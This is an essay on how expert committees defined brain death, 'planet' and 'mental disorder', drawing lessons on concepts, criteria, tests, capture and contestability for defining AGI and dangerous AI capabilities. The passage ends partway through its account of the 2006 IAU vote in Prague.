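# What past expert committees that defined contested thresholds teach about defining dangerous AI capabilities

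## What does it take to turn a disputed word into a threshold?

Expert committees sometimes have to fix the meaning of a word that people already use and argue about. Doctors and lawyers have done this for "dead", astronomers for "planet", and psychiatrists for "mental disorder". Companies and legislatures are now trying to do it for two terms in artificial intelligence (AI), "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) and "dangerous capability". AGI loosely means AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work. No exact definition is generally accepted, yet companies have signed contracts in which one side's rights depend on whether AGI exists. A dangerous capability is an ability that would let an AI model contribute to grave harm. The usual example is substantial help in making a biological weapon. Some developers' safety rules, and some laws, require extra safeguards once a model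 has such an ability.

People who apply a disputed word need a yes-or-no answer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Definition of Death*, a doctor in the 1960s who took a hopelessly unconscious patient off a ventilator risked breaking homicide law unless the patient already counted as dead. A textbook publisher has to state how many planets there are. Insurers need a diagnostic code before they can process a claim, as Zachar and Kendler point out in *The removal of pluto from the class of planets* (2012). And a company whose partner keeps certain rights only until AGI arrives needs to know whether AGI has arrived.

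Disputed words seldom correspond to a clear natural boundary. Many clinicians see dying as gradual, because organs fail at different times. There is also no obvious gap between round and irregular bodies in the Solar System. Margot, Gladman and Yang (2024), in *Quantitative Criteria for Defining Planets*, found that the transitional objects span a hundredfold range of mass. In psychiatry, Toffalini, Calderan and colleagues (2026), in *Categories or dimensions?*, reviewed 14 studies that used statistical methods designed to distinguish a separate category from the far end of a continuum. The evidence favoured a continuum for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder and language impairment.

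Measuring a different property sometimes reveals a gap. Margot and colleagues calculated a ratio, Π, for each of the 18 most massive bodies that orbit the Sun directly. Π is the body's mass divided by the smallest mass that could clear the surrounding orbital zone of debris within 10 billion years. For the Solar System, Π = 807 × m × a^(−9/8), where m is the body's mass in Earth masses and a is its distance from the Sun in units of Earth's distance. Π is 807 for Earth and about 0.03 for Pluto. All eight planets lie above 1, the other ten bodies lie below it, and a factor of about a thousand separates the groups.

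A committee that finds such a gap should check whether it came from combining different groups of people. Studies that reported autism as a separate category had very often merged people from clinics with people from elsewhere. When Toffalini and colleagues simulated this merging with continuous data, they consistently found false categories.

### Concept, criterion, test

The usual way to break a definition into parts comes from the debate over brain death, which is death determined by the loss of brain function while machines keep the heart and lungs working. *On the definition and criterion of death* (Bernat, Culver and Gert, 1981), written by a neurologist, a psychiatrist and a philosopher, divides a definition into three layers: the concept is what the word means, the criterion is the general condition that satisfies the concept, and the test is the procedure that shows whether a case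 meets the criterion.

Their concept of death was the permanent end of functioning of the organism as a whole, and their criterion was the total and irreversible loss of functioning of the whole brain. If the patient was on a ventilator, the test had to be a fully validated one of brain function. Otherwise, permanent loss of heartbeat and breathing was enough in most cases. Philosophers mostly work out the concept, lawyers and doctors choose the criterion together, and doctors alone devise the tests.

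It is easy to mistake a test for a criterion. Bernat, Culver and Gert's *Defining Death in Theory and Practice* argued that a US presidential commission had done so a year earlier in its model law, the Uniform Determination of Death Act (UDDA). The UDDA lets doctors declare death on either of two grounds: irreversible loss of circulation and breathing, or irreversible loss of all brain function. The paper replied that a criterion of death must be met by everyone who is dead and by no one who is alive. A man in an iron lung with a pacemaker has lost spontaneous breathing and heartbeat but may still be able to talk, so that loss is not sufficient for death. Being flattened by a steamroller is sufficient, but it is not a criterion either, because people also die in other ways.

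Most US states adopted the UDDA, the less tidy version, with little or no change. A Canadian commission had proposed a law much like the one the three critics wanted, with a single brain criterion and two ways of testing for it, but only Manitoba enacted it.

In 1972, the legal scholar Alexander Capron and the physician Leon Kass proposed four layers rather than three. They advised lawmakers to put only general physiological standards into statutes and leave out the specific tests. For AI, Wallach, Desai and Pangakis (2024), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, also distinguish four levels: a background concept, a "systematized" concept that spells it out, the measuring instruments, and the individual measurements. They find that machine-learning researchers tend to go directly from the background concept to the instrument. In the terms of 1981,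 such researchers have a concept and a test but no criterion, so it is unclear exactly what a high score shows.

A definition becomes operational when it states which observations or measurements settle whether the word applies. The table simplifies the layers for the three historical cases and for dangerous AI capability.

| Word | Concept | Criterion | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | The organism as a whole has permanently stopped functioning | Irreversible loss of all functions of the entire brain | Bedside examination of responsiveness, brainstem reflexes and breathing |
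| Planet | A major world, as opposed to one of a swarm (disputed) | Orbits the Sun, is nearly round, has cleared its orbital neighbourhood | No procedure in the 2006 text; a footnote lists the eight planets |
| Mental disorder | A disturbance that reflects a dysfunction in the person | A minimum number of listed symptoms, such as two of eleven for alcohol use disorder | A clinician's interview or a survey questionnaire |
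| Dangerous AI capability | An ability that could contribute to grave harm | For example, substantial help to someone trying to make a biological weapon | Question sets, trials with human users, expert probing of the model |

The definition of a planet that the International Astronomical Union adopted (IAU, 2006) contains no numbers. It requires a planet to have cleared the zone around its orbit, and Margot and colleagues ask how large that zone is and how clear it must be. Inside the Solar System, the answers are unnecessary because a footnote lists the eight planets. There is no such list for other stars, and no telescope now available can determine whether a planet there is nearly round, which the definition also requires.

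When people cannot run the proper test, they use a proxy, something easy to measure that stands in for what the definition is really about. The committee behind an earlier draft of the planet definition used mass and diameter as a proxy for roundness. *IAU Planet Definition Committee* (Ekers and Gingerich, 2006) explains that a body above 5 × 10^20 kilograms and 800 kilometres across would normally count as round, and that observation would settle the borderline cases. Orcus and Salacia, two icy bodies beyond Neptune, are both wider than 800 kilometres, but astronomers are still unsure of their shapes about twenty years after discovering them. In AI, the best-known proxy for how dangerous a model might be is training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into making it.

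### A fault at each layer

Measurement can't settle a disagreement about the concept itself. *Moons Are Planets* (Metzger, Grundy and colleagues, 2021) argues that the useful scientific concept of a planet is a geologically complex body, whatever it orbits. That definition would include several large moons, all of which the IAU's definition excludes. Better data on the moons would not resolve this, because the two sides want to use the word for different purposes. The paper also cites Lisa Messeri's argument that the vagueness of "planet" had been useful because it let different groups of researchers talk to one another without settling what they meant.

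A definition can work even when the concept behind it is disputed, though. *A survey of American neurologists about brain death* (Joffe, Anton and colleagues, 2012) found that most respondents did not share the standard rationale, which is that a brain-dead patient is dead because the organism has lost its unity. Their most common justification was the irreversible loss of consciousness, which no country accepts as sufficient for death. Neurologists still apply the same examination every day, and the disagreement surfaces mainly when someone outside the hospital asks why the examination shows death.

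Psychiatry's diagnostic criteria can miss the concept they are meant to capture. The American Psychiatric Association's *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM) defines mental disorder in general as involving a dysfunction in the person, then gives each diagnosis its own checklist. In *How Many People have Alcohol Use Disorders?*, Wakefield and Schmitz (2014) asked whether the alcohol checklists pick out people with a dysfunction. Some items, such as arguing with relatives about drinking, record harm that any heavy drinker can suffer. Two large US surveys using DSM checklists had estimated that 14 and 24 per cent of people have the disorder at some point in their lives. When Wakefield and Schmitz reanalysed the same data, counting only people with both a harm and a sign of dysfunction (either withdrawal symptoms or an inability to stop drinking), the rates dropped to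 6 and 6.8 per cent.

The drop alone is little evidence for the new rule, since any stricter rule lowers the count. The two surveys also nearly agree under the new rule, which is better evidence because a rule that tracks a real condition should produce similar results in similar populations. Still, Wakefield devised the theory of disorder behind the new rule, and the two authors concede that the same theory could produce other checklists.

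The legal criterion for brain death is stricter than the test for it. The UDDA requires the loss of "all functions of the entire brain", but the standard examination checks only some of them. Bernat reports in *Challenges to Brain Death in Revising the Uniform Determination of Death Act* (2023) that up to half of the patients who meet the examination's requirements keep some function in the hypothalamus, which helps regulate hormones. The American Academy of Neurology considers this remaining function inconsequential. Critics whose arguments appear in *Addressing the Problem of Brain Death Misdiagnosis* conclude that doctors test for partial brain death and infer the rest. Someone who holds to the statute will consider these patients misdiagnosed, but most neurologists would sooner say that the statute is badly worded.

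### When something follows from the verdict

Lawmakers could close that gap by loosening the criterion to require only the loss of the brain's major functions, or doctors could close it by tightening the test to require a scan showing that blood no longer reaches the brain. Bernat expects the organ-donation community to resist the scan because fewer patients would qualify as donors.

A description sorts things, and people may ignore it, but a threshold changes what they must or may do once someone judges that a case has crossed it. Duties, rights or money depend on that judgement, so somebody gains when the threshold moves. Under the narrower alcohol criterion, for instance, the share of the population with an untreated disorder fell from 19 per cent to 3.4 per cent in one of the two surveys, a large difference to anyone who plans or sells treatment. A developer gains if its model falls just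 short of a threshold that triggers expensive safeguards, and a partner whose rights end when AGI arrives gains if AGI is late.

"Planet" is close to the descriptive end. Ron Ekers, then president of the IAU, wrote that no national or international law could enforce such decisions, which only set conventions. Zachar and Kendler observe that leaving a question of classification open usually has fewer consequences in astronomy than in psychiatry. Even so, a small practical problem forced the IAU to define the word. It named planets and minor bodies by different procedures, so it could not name a newly found object, later called Eris, until it had decided which Eris was. Metzger and colleagues think the IAU should have changed the naming rules instead. In other fields too, when a word needs a definition because a rule uses it, rewriting the rule may be easier than defining the word.

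A committee can also draw several lines for different purposes. Amir Halevy and Baruch Brody argued in 1993 that different purposes call for different points in the process of dying, which could mean one line for organ donation and another for life insurance. Opponents reply that people treat life and death as mutually exclusive and would be bewildered to hear that a relative was partly dead. *Defining Death Anew* also illustrates a practical worry about having several lines. Before the UDDA, a patient could be dead in one US state while an identical patient in another state was alive, and lawyers and officials found this hard to defend.

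A threshold can be useful even if it does not mark a natural boundary. Toffalini and colleagues accept that a diagnosis may govern access to services and help at school even where the underlying trait is continuous. People who use such a threshold then have to defend it by what it achieves, because they cannot appeal to a natural boundary.

### Stability, capture, contestability

Three questions apply to every case. Stability is how long a definition keeps the same wording, the same tests and the same verdicts, which can change separately. The DSM has carried six definitions of mental disorder since 1980, and Vacca, Mura and colleagues (2025), in *Definitions of "Mental Disorder" from DSM-III to DSM-5*, find the same basic structure in all of them despite much rewording. For alcohol, the fifth edition merged two diagnoses into one and set a new minimum of two symptoms out of eleven. Yet when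 researchers applied the old and new rules to a single set of data, the lifetime rate moved only from 31 to 32 per cent. (A steady total can hide people moving in both directions.)

Capture occurs when parties who gain from a particular verdict shape a definition, its tests or the panel that applies it. Having an interest in the verdict isn't enough to show capture. Many of the people who know most about brain death work in hospitals that rely on the diagnosis, and a panel without them would know less. To establish capture, one would want evidence of how an interested party influenced the text and also, though this is harder to get, some reason to think the text would otherwise have been different. The choice of members is one place to look. The astronomer Alan Boss applied to the IAU's first working group the old saying that whoever picks a committee picks its result.

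Contestability is whether those affected can challenge a definition or a verdict, before whom, and with what effect. A family may accept the legal definition of death but dispute how the doctor carried out the examination, or accept the examination but reject the definition. An explicit criterion makes both kinds of challenge easier. Wallach and colleagues make a similar case for AI, arguing that spelling out a concept lets people from outside the field join the debate over it. The three properties can also conflict. A definition will not remain stable for long if anyone can reopen it, and a definition that never changes may have lasted because it suits certain people.

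### What three cases can support

The definitions of death, planet and mental disorder are famous because people fought over them, which makes them a poor sample. The IAU also standardised the names of the constellations in 1922, but no comparable quarrel followed, and definitions like that leave historians little to study. The three cases can therefore show that something is possible and how it came about, but not how often it happens. For example, they show that doctors can work for decades with a test that does not match the legal criterion.

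Three cases would be too few to estimate rates well, even if they had been chosen at random. Suppose interested parties captured 63 per cent of all expert definitions. Three definitions picked at random would still all be free of capture about one time in twenty, so finding no capture in three cases is not enough to confidently rule out a rate that high.

The things being classified also differ in how a definition affects them. Calling Pluto a dwarf planet does not change Pluto, but Zachar and Kendler argue that calling homosexuality a disorder changed what it was like to be homosexual. An AI model differs from both because the company that builds it can read the threshold first and train the model, or choose the tests, with that threshold in mind.

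## How did brain death become a legal definition of death?

Before hospitals had ventilators, doctors had little reason to ask whether a person died when the heart stopped or when the brain did. The brainstem, which joins the brain to the spinal cord, sends the signals that drive breathing. If an injury destroys it, breathing stops and the heart soon fails for lack of oxygen. If the heart fails first, the brain loses its blood supply and dies within minutes. A doctor who found no pulse and no breathing could therefore be confident that the brain had died or soon would.

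A ventilator does the work of the chest muscles, and the heart can beat without any signal from the brain. A patient whose brain has completely stopped working can therefore have a pulse, warm skin and a moving chest. French neurophysiologists described such patients in 1959 and called their condition *coma dépassé*, a state beyond coma. They found no reflexes and no electrical activity, and autopsies showed extensive destruction of the brain. By the traditional standard, these patients were alive until their hearts stopped. In adults, that usually took two to ten days, according to *Defining Death* (1981), a report by the President's Commission, which Congress had asked to study the question.

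### The Harvard committee

Early in 1968 Henry Beecher, an anaesthetist at Harvard Medical School, persuaded the school's dean to set up a committee on the problem. Ten of its thirteen members were physicians, and the others were a lawyer, a theologian and a historian of science. In their report, *A Definition of Irreversible Coma* (1968), they gave two reasons for wanting a new definition. Patients with irreversibly damaged brains were a burden on their families, on hospitals and on other people who needed the beds. Obsolete criteria could also cause controversy when surgeons wanted organs for transplant. (People still dispute how far the need for organs drove the committee.)

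The committee's tests required the patient to be wholly unresponsive, not even groaning at intense pain. Doctors watched for at least an hour for any spontaneous movement or breathing, and could switch the ventilator off for three minutes to see whether the patient tried to breathe. The pupils had to be wide and fixed even in bright light, and the eyes had to stay still when a doctor ran ice water into the ears. The patient had to show no blinking, swallowing or yawning, and tapping a tendon usually produced no reflex. A flat electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity, gave further confirmation where a hospital had the equipment. Doctors then repeated all the tests at least 24 hours later. They could not rely on the results if the patient's temperature was below 32.2 °C or if the patient had taken barbiturates or similar drugs, because cold and sedation can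 both shut the brain down temporarily.

The report did not explain why someone in this state is dead. It came closest near the start, where the committee wrote that an organ with no possibility of functioning again is "for all practical purposes dead". That may show that the brain is dead, but a person whose kidneys have permanently failed is still alive. The ethicist Robert Truog made a similar point in the Harvard Gazette's *Harvard ethicist Robert Truog on why brain death remains controversial* (2018). He said the committee could tell when a patient would never wake up, but the step from there to death is not entirely intuitive. The word "coma" was also a problem, because only a living person can be in one.

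Beecher's committee also thought that no new statute was necessary, because American courts treated death as a question of fact and relied on doctors to answer it. One of the cases it discussed suggests otherwise. After a car crash in 1957, a man was dead at the scene, and his wife lay unconscious in hospital for 17 days before she died. A petitioner wanted to prove that they had died at the same moment, but the Arkansas Supreme Court would not hear the medical evidence and held that someone who is breathing, though unconscious, is not dead. The committee was worried enough about the law to advise doctors to declare death before turning off the ventilator, so that they would not be turning it off on someone the law still counted as alive. But this sequence protects a doctor only if the courts accept the grounds for the declaration.

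The tests were good predictors of permanent loss of brain function. Thirteen years later, the President's Commission reported that nobody who met the Harvard criteria had ever regained any brain function, even with the ventilator left on. But the Commission also found that the Harvard committee had not realised that spinal reflexes often persist or return after the brain has permanently stopped working, and had been vague about how to test for breathing and how to rule out drugs as the cause.

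### From Kansas to a uniform Act

In 1970 Kansas passed the first American statute to recognise brain-based death, proposed by a legislator who was also a physician. It defined death by loss of heart and lung function in one paragraph and by loss of brain function in another, without explaining how the two were related. Transplants were in the news, and the law seemed to create a looser standard of death for organ donors. Alexander Capron and Leon Kass wrote a model law in 1972 to remove that impression. Under their version, doctors would judge death by brain function only when machines made it impossible to judge by the heart and lungs.

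Other drafters then wrote their own model laws. The American Bar Association's 1975 model mentioned only the brain, which made it look irrelevant to most deaths. Illinois and Connecticut put their brain-death provisions in their organ donation laws. In February 1981, doctors in Connecticut found that a patient named Melanie Bacchiochi had irreversibly lost all brain function. Her physician would not remove the ventilator because the state's brain-death law applied only to transplants, though he could have declared her dead that day if she had been a donor.

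By the summer of 1981, 27 states had statutes defining death, which the President's Commission sorted into seven groups. The Commission thought the statutes all had the same intent, but it considered the variety harmful, partly because legislators who were offered several models without a clear explanation of the differences were wary of all of them.

By then Capron had become the Commission's executive director. In May 1980 he met representatives of the American Bar Association, the American Medical Association and the national body that drafts uniform state laws, each of which had its own model law. Together they wrote the UDDA to replace all three. The Commission heard its medical witnesses two months later and approved the Act and its own report in July 1981, so the report is largely a defence of wording that already existed. Drafting the Act before hearing the witnesses may not have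 mattered much, since every physician who testified wanted the law to recognise the irreversible loss of brain function.

### The case for the whole brain

The Commission tried to supply the concept of death that the Harvard committee had left out, and offered two versions. In the first, life is the integrated working of the body's main systems, and the brain, heart and lungs are so closely linked that losing any one soon stops the rest. In the second, the brain matters most because it regulates everything else, and pulse and breath are only signs that it is working. In both versions, if the brain has stopped working, the heart keeps beating only because of the ventilator.

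Critics asked why the brain should count for more than the liver or the skin, which people also need to live. The President's Commission admitted that singling out the brain was a choice, but defended it mainly on the grounds that the brain regulates the body, which fails quickly without it.

A more difficult objection is that the machines and drugs of intensive care may replace the lower brain, much as a pump replaces the heart during surgery, so that a patient with no brain function is dying but not yet dead. Some of these patients keep a steady temperature and blood pressure, and their bodies still metabolise food and dispose of waste. The Commission replied that a ventilator replaces only the muscles of the chest, and that nothing replaces the brainstem's many other functions. It asked readers to imagine a headless body after doctors had stopped the bleeding and connected the lungs to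 a ventilator. Few people would call that body alive. But the Commission conceded that it was not easy to state precisely what makes a patient with a working brainstem alive and a patient without one dead.

The Commission didn't think it had to settle which concept of death was correct. Daniel Wikler, a philosopher who favoured a quite different concept, had told it that people might agree on a policy without agreeing on the concept. Under nearly every concept the Commission considered, a person with no brain function at all was dead. The exception was the view that life lasts as long as blood and air keep moving.

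### The words of the Act

The UDDA allows doctors to declare death on the basis of "irreversible cessation of all functions of the entire brain, including the brain stem". They must make the determination "in accordance with accepted medical standards". The Commission also kept the heart-lung criterion, both for continuity and because doctors would still use it for most deaths. In its survey of four acute-care hospitals, only about 8 per cent of the patients who died could have been declared dead by brain criteria before their hearts stopped.

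The word "irreversible" has turned out to be ambiguous. In the strict sense, a function has ceased irreversibly when nobody could restore it with the technology available. But the word can also be read as "permanent", meaning that the function will not restart by itself and nobody is going to try to restart it. When a terminally ill patient has asked not to be resuscitated, doctors declare death soon after the heart stops, although resuscitation might have worked. The same is true of some organ donors, whom doctors take off life support and typically declare dead five minutes after circulation stops. In the strict sense, these donors may still be alive. Capron told Bernat that the drafters had used the two words interchangeably and had meant "permanent". The President's Commission did foresee that the line would move as medicine improved, and remarked that many people declared dead of heart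 failure in the 1930s could have been revived in a modern hospital.

The drafters made the phrase "all functions of the entire brain" emphatic to exclude patients who had lost only consciousness and patients with damage to the brainstem alone. They chose "functions" because "activity" would have been too strict, since scattered cells can go on producing electrical signals after the brain has stopped doing anything for the body. They also decided against requiring the brain's physical destruction, which some critics wanted because an intact organ might start working again. The Commission compared that requirement to an eighteenth-century proposal that doctors should wait for the corpse to rot.

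The phrase "accepted medical standards" replaced several earlier ones. The uniform-law body's 1978 model had called for "reasonable" standards, and the Commission feared that a jury might later find a common medical practice unreasonable. "Accepted" ties the standard to what doctors do in practice. A procedure qualifies if a substantial and reputable body of practitioners supports it, even if support is not universal.

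### Four answers for the same patients

The table shows how the main rival standards classify three kinds of patient.

| Standard | No brain function, on a ventilator | Brainstem destroyed, upper brain spared | Permanently unconscious, breathing unaided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole brain (United States) | Dead | Alive | Alive |
| Brainstem (United Kingdom) | Dead | Dead | Alive |
| Higher brain | Dead | Dead if consciousness cannot return | Dead |
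| No brain standard | Alive | Alive | Alive |

British doctors, influenced by the neurologist Christopher Pallis, test for loss of brainstem function. Consciousness and breathing both depend on the brainstem, and nearly all signals between the brain and the body pass through it. American physicians in 1981 thought brainstem testing alone was not reliable enough and wanted the option of an EEG or a blood-flow scan. According to Bernat, the British and American standards give different results only in the relatively few patients whose brainstem has failed but whose cerebral hemispheres have not.

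Supporters of a higher-brain standard argue that thinking and feeling make someone a person, and that a body which has permanently lost both is no longer that person, even if it breathes. Many American neurologists seem to think similarly, according to the survey described earlier. The President's Commission objected that nobody agrees on what is essential to being a person, and that some versions of the idea would cast doubt on whether people with severe dementia count as persons. It also pointed to Karen Ann Quinlan, who was in a vegetative state and had breathed unaided for five years since doctors removed her ventilator. A higher-brain standard would count her as dead, and the Commission would not accept that she could be buried. The standard would also be hard to apply, because doctors can't reliably tell whether some apparently unconscious patients have hidden awareness.

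Other people reject every brain standard. Two rabbis who testified to the Commission interpreted Jewish law in opposite ways. J. David Bleich held that death requires the blood to stop flowing, while Moses Tendler compared complete loss of brain function to decapitation. The neurologist Alan Shewmon and the ethicist Franklin Miller make a secular case against brain standards in the Hastings Center's *Revising the Legal Standard for Determining Death*. They suggest that doctors declare death only when circulation, breathing and brain function have all permanently ceased. This would end the removal of organs from brain-dead donors whose hearts are still beating. They think surgeons could still obtain organs from consenting donors after doctors withdraw life support and the heart stops, but the change would be large. The President's Council on Bioethics noted in its 2008 report, *Controversies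 in the Determination of Death*, that most organs from deceased donors in the United States came from people declared dead by the brain standard.

### The bedside examination

An examination for brain death today follows much the same order as in 1968, with more safeguards.

1. **Find the cause.** Doctors must know what injured the brain, and the injury must be severe enough to explain the patient's condition. The medical consultants whose guidelines appear as an appendix to the Commission's report traced most problems with the diagnosis to neglect of this step.
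2. **Exclude conditions that imitate brain death.** These include low body temperature, sedatives, paralysing drugs and disturbed blood chemistry. When cold is the concern, current American guidance calls for a wait of at least 24 hours after the patient has been warmed to above 36 °C, as *Role of Clinical and Multimodality Neuroimaging in the Evaluation of Brain Death* explains.
3. **Confirm coma.** The patient must not respond to anything, including pain. Movements that arise in the spinal cord do not count as responses.
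4. **Test the brainstem reflexes.** Each reflex depends on a particular level of the brainstem, as Sreedhar and Thomas (2009), in *Brain death and the apnea test*, set out. The pupils' response to light tests the midbrain, at the top. Blinking when something touches the eye, and eye movements when a doctor turns the head or puts ice water in the ear, test the pons, in the middle. Gagging and coughing test the medulla, at the bottom.
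5. **Test for breathing.** In the apnea test, as the 1981 consultants described it, doctors give the patient pure oxygen for ten minutes and then disconnect the ventilator while oxygen continues to flow into the lungs. The oxygen protects any brain cells that are still alive. Carbon dioxide builds up in the blood, and above a pressure of 60 millimetres of mercury it should set off an attempt to breathe in anyone whose brainstem can still respond. Reaching that level usually takes about ten minutes. Any effort to breathe rules out brain death.

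Sometimes an injury makes a step impossible, as when extensive facial injuries prevent doctors from testing the response to ice water. Doctors then complete the steps they can and look for an absence of blood flow in the brain or of electrical activity in its cortex, according to the MSD Manuals' *Guidelines for Determining Brain Death/Death by Neurologic Criteria*. *Determination of Brain Death/Death by Neurologic Criteria in Adults* (Cormier, Marinelli and colleagues, 2026) provides a visual guide to the procedure, partly because hospitals vary so much in how they follow it.

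### The function that nobody tests

None of these steps examines the hypothalamus, a small region above the brainstem. It supplies vasopressin, a hormone that makes the kidneys retain water. Patients who lack vasopressin pass large volumes of dilute urine, a condition called diabetes insipidus. If a brain-dead patient does not develop it, the hypothalamus is probably still working to some extent.

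Estimates of how often this happens differ. The figure given earlier was up to half, but *Brain Death and Management of Potential Organ Donor* reports diabetes insipidus in about 80 per cent of brain-dead patients, which would leave a fifth without it. Bernat explains that part of the blood supply to this region comes from outside the skull, so it can continue after swelling has cut off blood to the rest of the brain.

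One reply from defenders of current practice is that the Act never covered functions of this kind. The 1981 consultants wrote that the relevant functions are the "clinically ascertainable" ones, meaning roughly what a doctor can establish by examining the patient, and the Commission had set aside cell activity that makes no difference to the organism as a whole. But the Commission printed the consultants' guidelines without formally adopting them. And as Shewmon and Miller point out in the Hastings Center essay, hospitals can easily detect this function by measuring the concentration of the urine. Controlling the body's water also seems to be the sort of regulation that the Commission cited as its reason for treating the brain as special.

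The American Academy of Neurology responds that the remaining function is inconsequential. This is hard to fault as a prediction about patients, because a working hypothalamus does not bring back consciousness or breathing. But it is a much weaker reading of the statute, since "all functions" has no exception for unimportant ones. The British standard largely avoids the problem because it concerns only the brainstem.

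A defender can also rely on the Act's second sentence. If the profession accepts the tests, a patient who meets them is legally dead, even if the hypothalamus still functions. But the first sentence then has very little effect on who counts as dead. *The Uniform Determination of Death Act is Being Revised* (Lewis, 2022) listed the hormone's status among the questions that the Act's drafters still had to settle, and a later attempt to reword the Act failed.

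### Bodies that did not fail

A working hypothalamus is a problem for the statute, but Shewmon's research on survival is a bigger problem for the concept behind it, because the Commission had relied on the idea that a body without a functioning brain quickly breaks down. In 1998 he collected cases in which doctors had kept up support after diagnosing brain death. Joffe, Khaira and de Caen (2021), in *The intractable problems with brain death and possible solutions*, count 161 patients in his collection whose bodies survived for at least a week, 32 for at least four weeks and 7 for more than six months. (*Frequency of use of the religious exemption in New Jersey cases* gives 175 rather than 161.) In one case, a boy developed meningitis at the age of four and met the criteria for brain death. His body survived for another 20 years, mostly at home, with a ventilator and a feeding tube. The autopsy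 found no identifiable nerve tissue inside his skull.

The bodies of brain-dead patients on life support can heal wounds, fight infections and maintain their temperature. Doctors have supported several pregnant women in this state for weeks or months until the fetus was viable.

Published cases can't show how often a brain-dead body would survive for long on support, because doctors usually withdraw support soon after the diagnosis and are more likely to write up a remarkable survival. Doctors who have maintained such bodies also report frequent complications and heavy use of resources. But a few sound counterexamples, however rare, are enough to refute the claim that a human body cannot remain integrated without a brain.

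According to *Neuroscience and Brain Death Controversies*, the President's Council on Bioethics conceded in 2008 that some parts of a brain-dead body go on working together. The Council kept the whole-brain standard but no longer justified it by the loss of integration. Its new reason was that the patient can no longer do the basic work of a living thing, which in people includes being conscious or having the drive to breathe.

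Bernat still defends the older idea in a modified form. He and his opponents largely agree that death is the end of the organism as a whole, but they disagree about how much must remain for a body to count as an organism. Shewmon sets a low threshold. According to *How many ways can you die*, he holds that a body is an organism if it has at least one property that arises from its parts working together and belongs to the whole. Bernat thinks machines are sustaining a set of organs after brain death, and the functions that made them a single organism are gone. More autopsies or longer survival records would not settle this disagreement, because both sides can accept the same facts about the same body.

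### What the law left to doctors

The argument over concepts of death has had little effect on hospitals, partly because the drafters followed Capron and Kass's advice to put only the criterion into the statute and leave the tests to the medical profession. The President's Commission reasoned that new tests would keep appearing but new concepts would not, and that listing the tests in the statute would discourage doctors from developing better ones.

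It was right on that point. The Harvard committee had told doctors to switch off the ventilator for three minutes to check for breathing and to repeat every test after 24 hours, and it had expected tendon reflexes to be absent. By 1981 the consultants were using a ten-minute apnea test, accepting spinal reflexes and, in many cases, waiting only six or twelve hours. Doctors can make changes like these without a vote in the legislature.

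The disadvantage is that nobody is responsible for checking that the tests still establish what the statute requires. The wording of the medical guidance has moved away from the law's. MDedge's *New guidelines for determining brain death released* summarises the current American standard, from 2023, as "permanent loss of function of the brain", whereas the Act uses the words "irreversible" and "all functions". The Act also doesn't name the body whose standards count as accepted. *Addressing the Problem of Brain Death Misdiagnosis* reports that some neurologists think it should be the American Academy of Neurology.

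## How did astronomers define a planet, and has the definition held?

More than once, better telescopes revealed objects that did not fit the existing idea of a planet, just as ventilators produced patients who did not fit the traditional definition of death. When astronomers found Ceres between Mars and Jupiter in 1801, they called it a planet. By 1851 they knew of 15 bodies in the same region, and they moved them all into a separate catalogue of asteroids without holding a vote.

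The American astronomer Clyde Tombaugh discovered Pluto in 1930. At first astronomers thought it was about as large as Earth, but it is smaller than the Moon, and its long, tilted orbit takes it inside Neptune's for part of each circuit. From 1992, astronomers kept finding other icy bodies in similar orbits, in a region they call the Kuiper Belt. In 1999 someone proposed giving Pluto a number in the catalogue of minor planets while leaving it on the list of planets. The public outcry was so strong that the IAU announced it had no plans to remove Pluto from the list.

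In July 2005 a team led by Mike Brown, of the California Institute of Technology, announced the discovery of Eris. During the 2006 debate, astronomers believed that Eris was larger than Pluto. It has since turned out to be slightly smaller but about 25 per cent more massive (National Geographic, *Pluto Got Demoted 20 Years Ago*, 2026). The mistake probably made little difference, because a more massive body in the same region makes it just as hard to justify counting Pluto as a planet but not Eris.

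After finding Eris, astronomers could still have counted both it and Pluto as planets, along with any similar objects they found later. The philosopher Matthew Slater has made this point, comparing the dispute with the older one over how to classify the platypus. In his view, anyone who treats the new discoveries as a reason to exclude Pluto is relying on a norm about what makes a classification good.

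### Two committees

The IAU appointed a panel of 19 astronomers in March 2004, more than a year before astronomers announced the discovery of Eris. Fifteen of the panelists were members of the main American society in the field, the AAS Division for Planetary Sciences (2006). The panel had to set out the possible definitions and report how much support each one had. It finished in October 2005 without agreeing on a definition.

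Accounts of the split differ. The panel's chair, Williams (2007), wrote in *Working Group on Definition of Planet* that the panel had sent two options to the IAU's executive, but he gave no vote counts. The Space Review's *Inside the planet definition process* (2006), a journalist's eyewitness account, lists three options. The first would have defined a planet as anything more than 2,000 kilometres across, the second as anything rounded by its own gravity, and the third as anything with no body of comparable size in its orbital neighbourhood. Some other accounts add that the three options received eleven, eight and six votes, with members free to support more than one. If those figures are right, the option least popular with the specialists was the idea later used to exclude Pluto.

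Ron Ekers, the IAU's president, thought the panel had agreed on the science but not on social and cultural matters such as Pluto's status. The executive therefore chose different kinds of people for a second committee. Its seven members included the historian of astronomy Owen Gingerich, as chair, and the science writer Dava Sobel. Ekers and Gingerich record that the IAU asked the committee to weigh the scientific facts against "the need for social acceptance of any change".

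On the second morning of the committee's meeting in Paris, several members admitted they had slept badly, worried that they would never agree, but by the evening they were unanimous. Their draft defined a planet as any body that orbited a star, had enough mass for its gravity to make it nearly round, and was neither a star nor a satellite of a planet. "Nature decides whether or not an object is a planet," said Richard Binzel, a planetary scientist on the committee, in *Nine Planets Become 12 with Controversial New Definition*.

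Under this rule, the Solar System would have had twelve planets. The draft kept Pluto and added Ceres, Eris and Pluto's largest moon, Charon. Charon qualified because the point around which it and Pluto revolve lies in the space between them, and the draft treated such a pair as a double planet. Another twelve bodies were listed as ones that might qualify once astronomers knew their shapes better.

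### The week in Prague

The IAU's General Assembly, which meets every three years, opened in Prague in August 2006. Astronomers normally see draft resolutions months before an assembly, but the executive kept the one defining a planet secret until 16 August, eight days before the vote. Ekers told The Space Review that it did so because it feared a heated debate and a flood of e-mails.

The debate was already heated, and little time remained for it. At a crowded meeting of the planetary scientists on 18 August, many speakers objected that the draft ignored what a body had done in the Solar System and could expand the list of planets to several dozen. The exoplanet researcher David Charbonneau described the Solar System as eight fully formed planets and hundreds of thousands of "fascinating byproducts" of their formation. Two Uruguayan astronomers, Gonzalo Tancredi and Julio Ángel Fernández,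 had drafted an alternative that defined a planet as "by far the largest object in its local population". In a straw poll, about 18 people supported the committee's draft and more than 50 opposed it.

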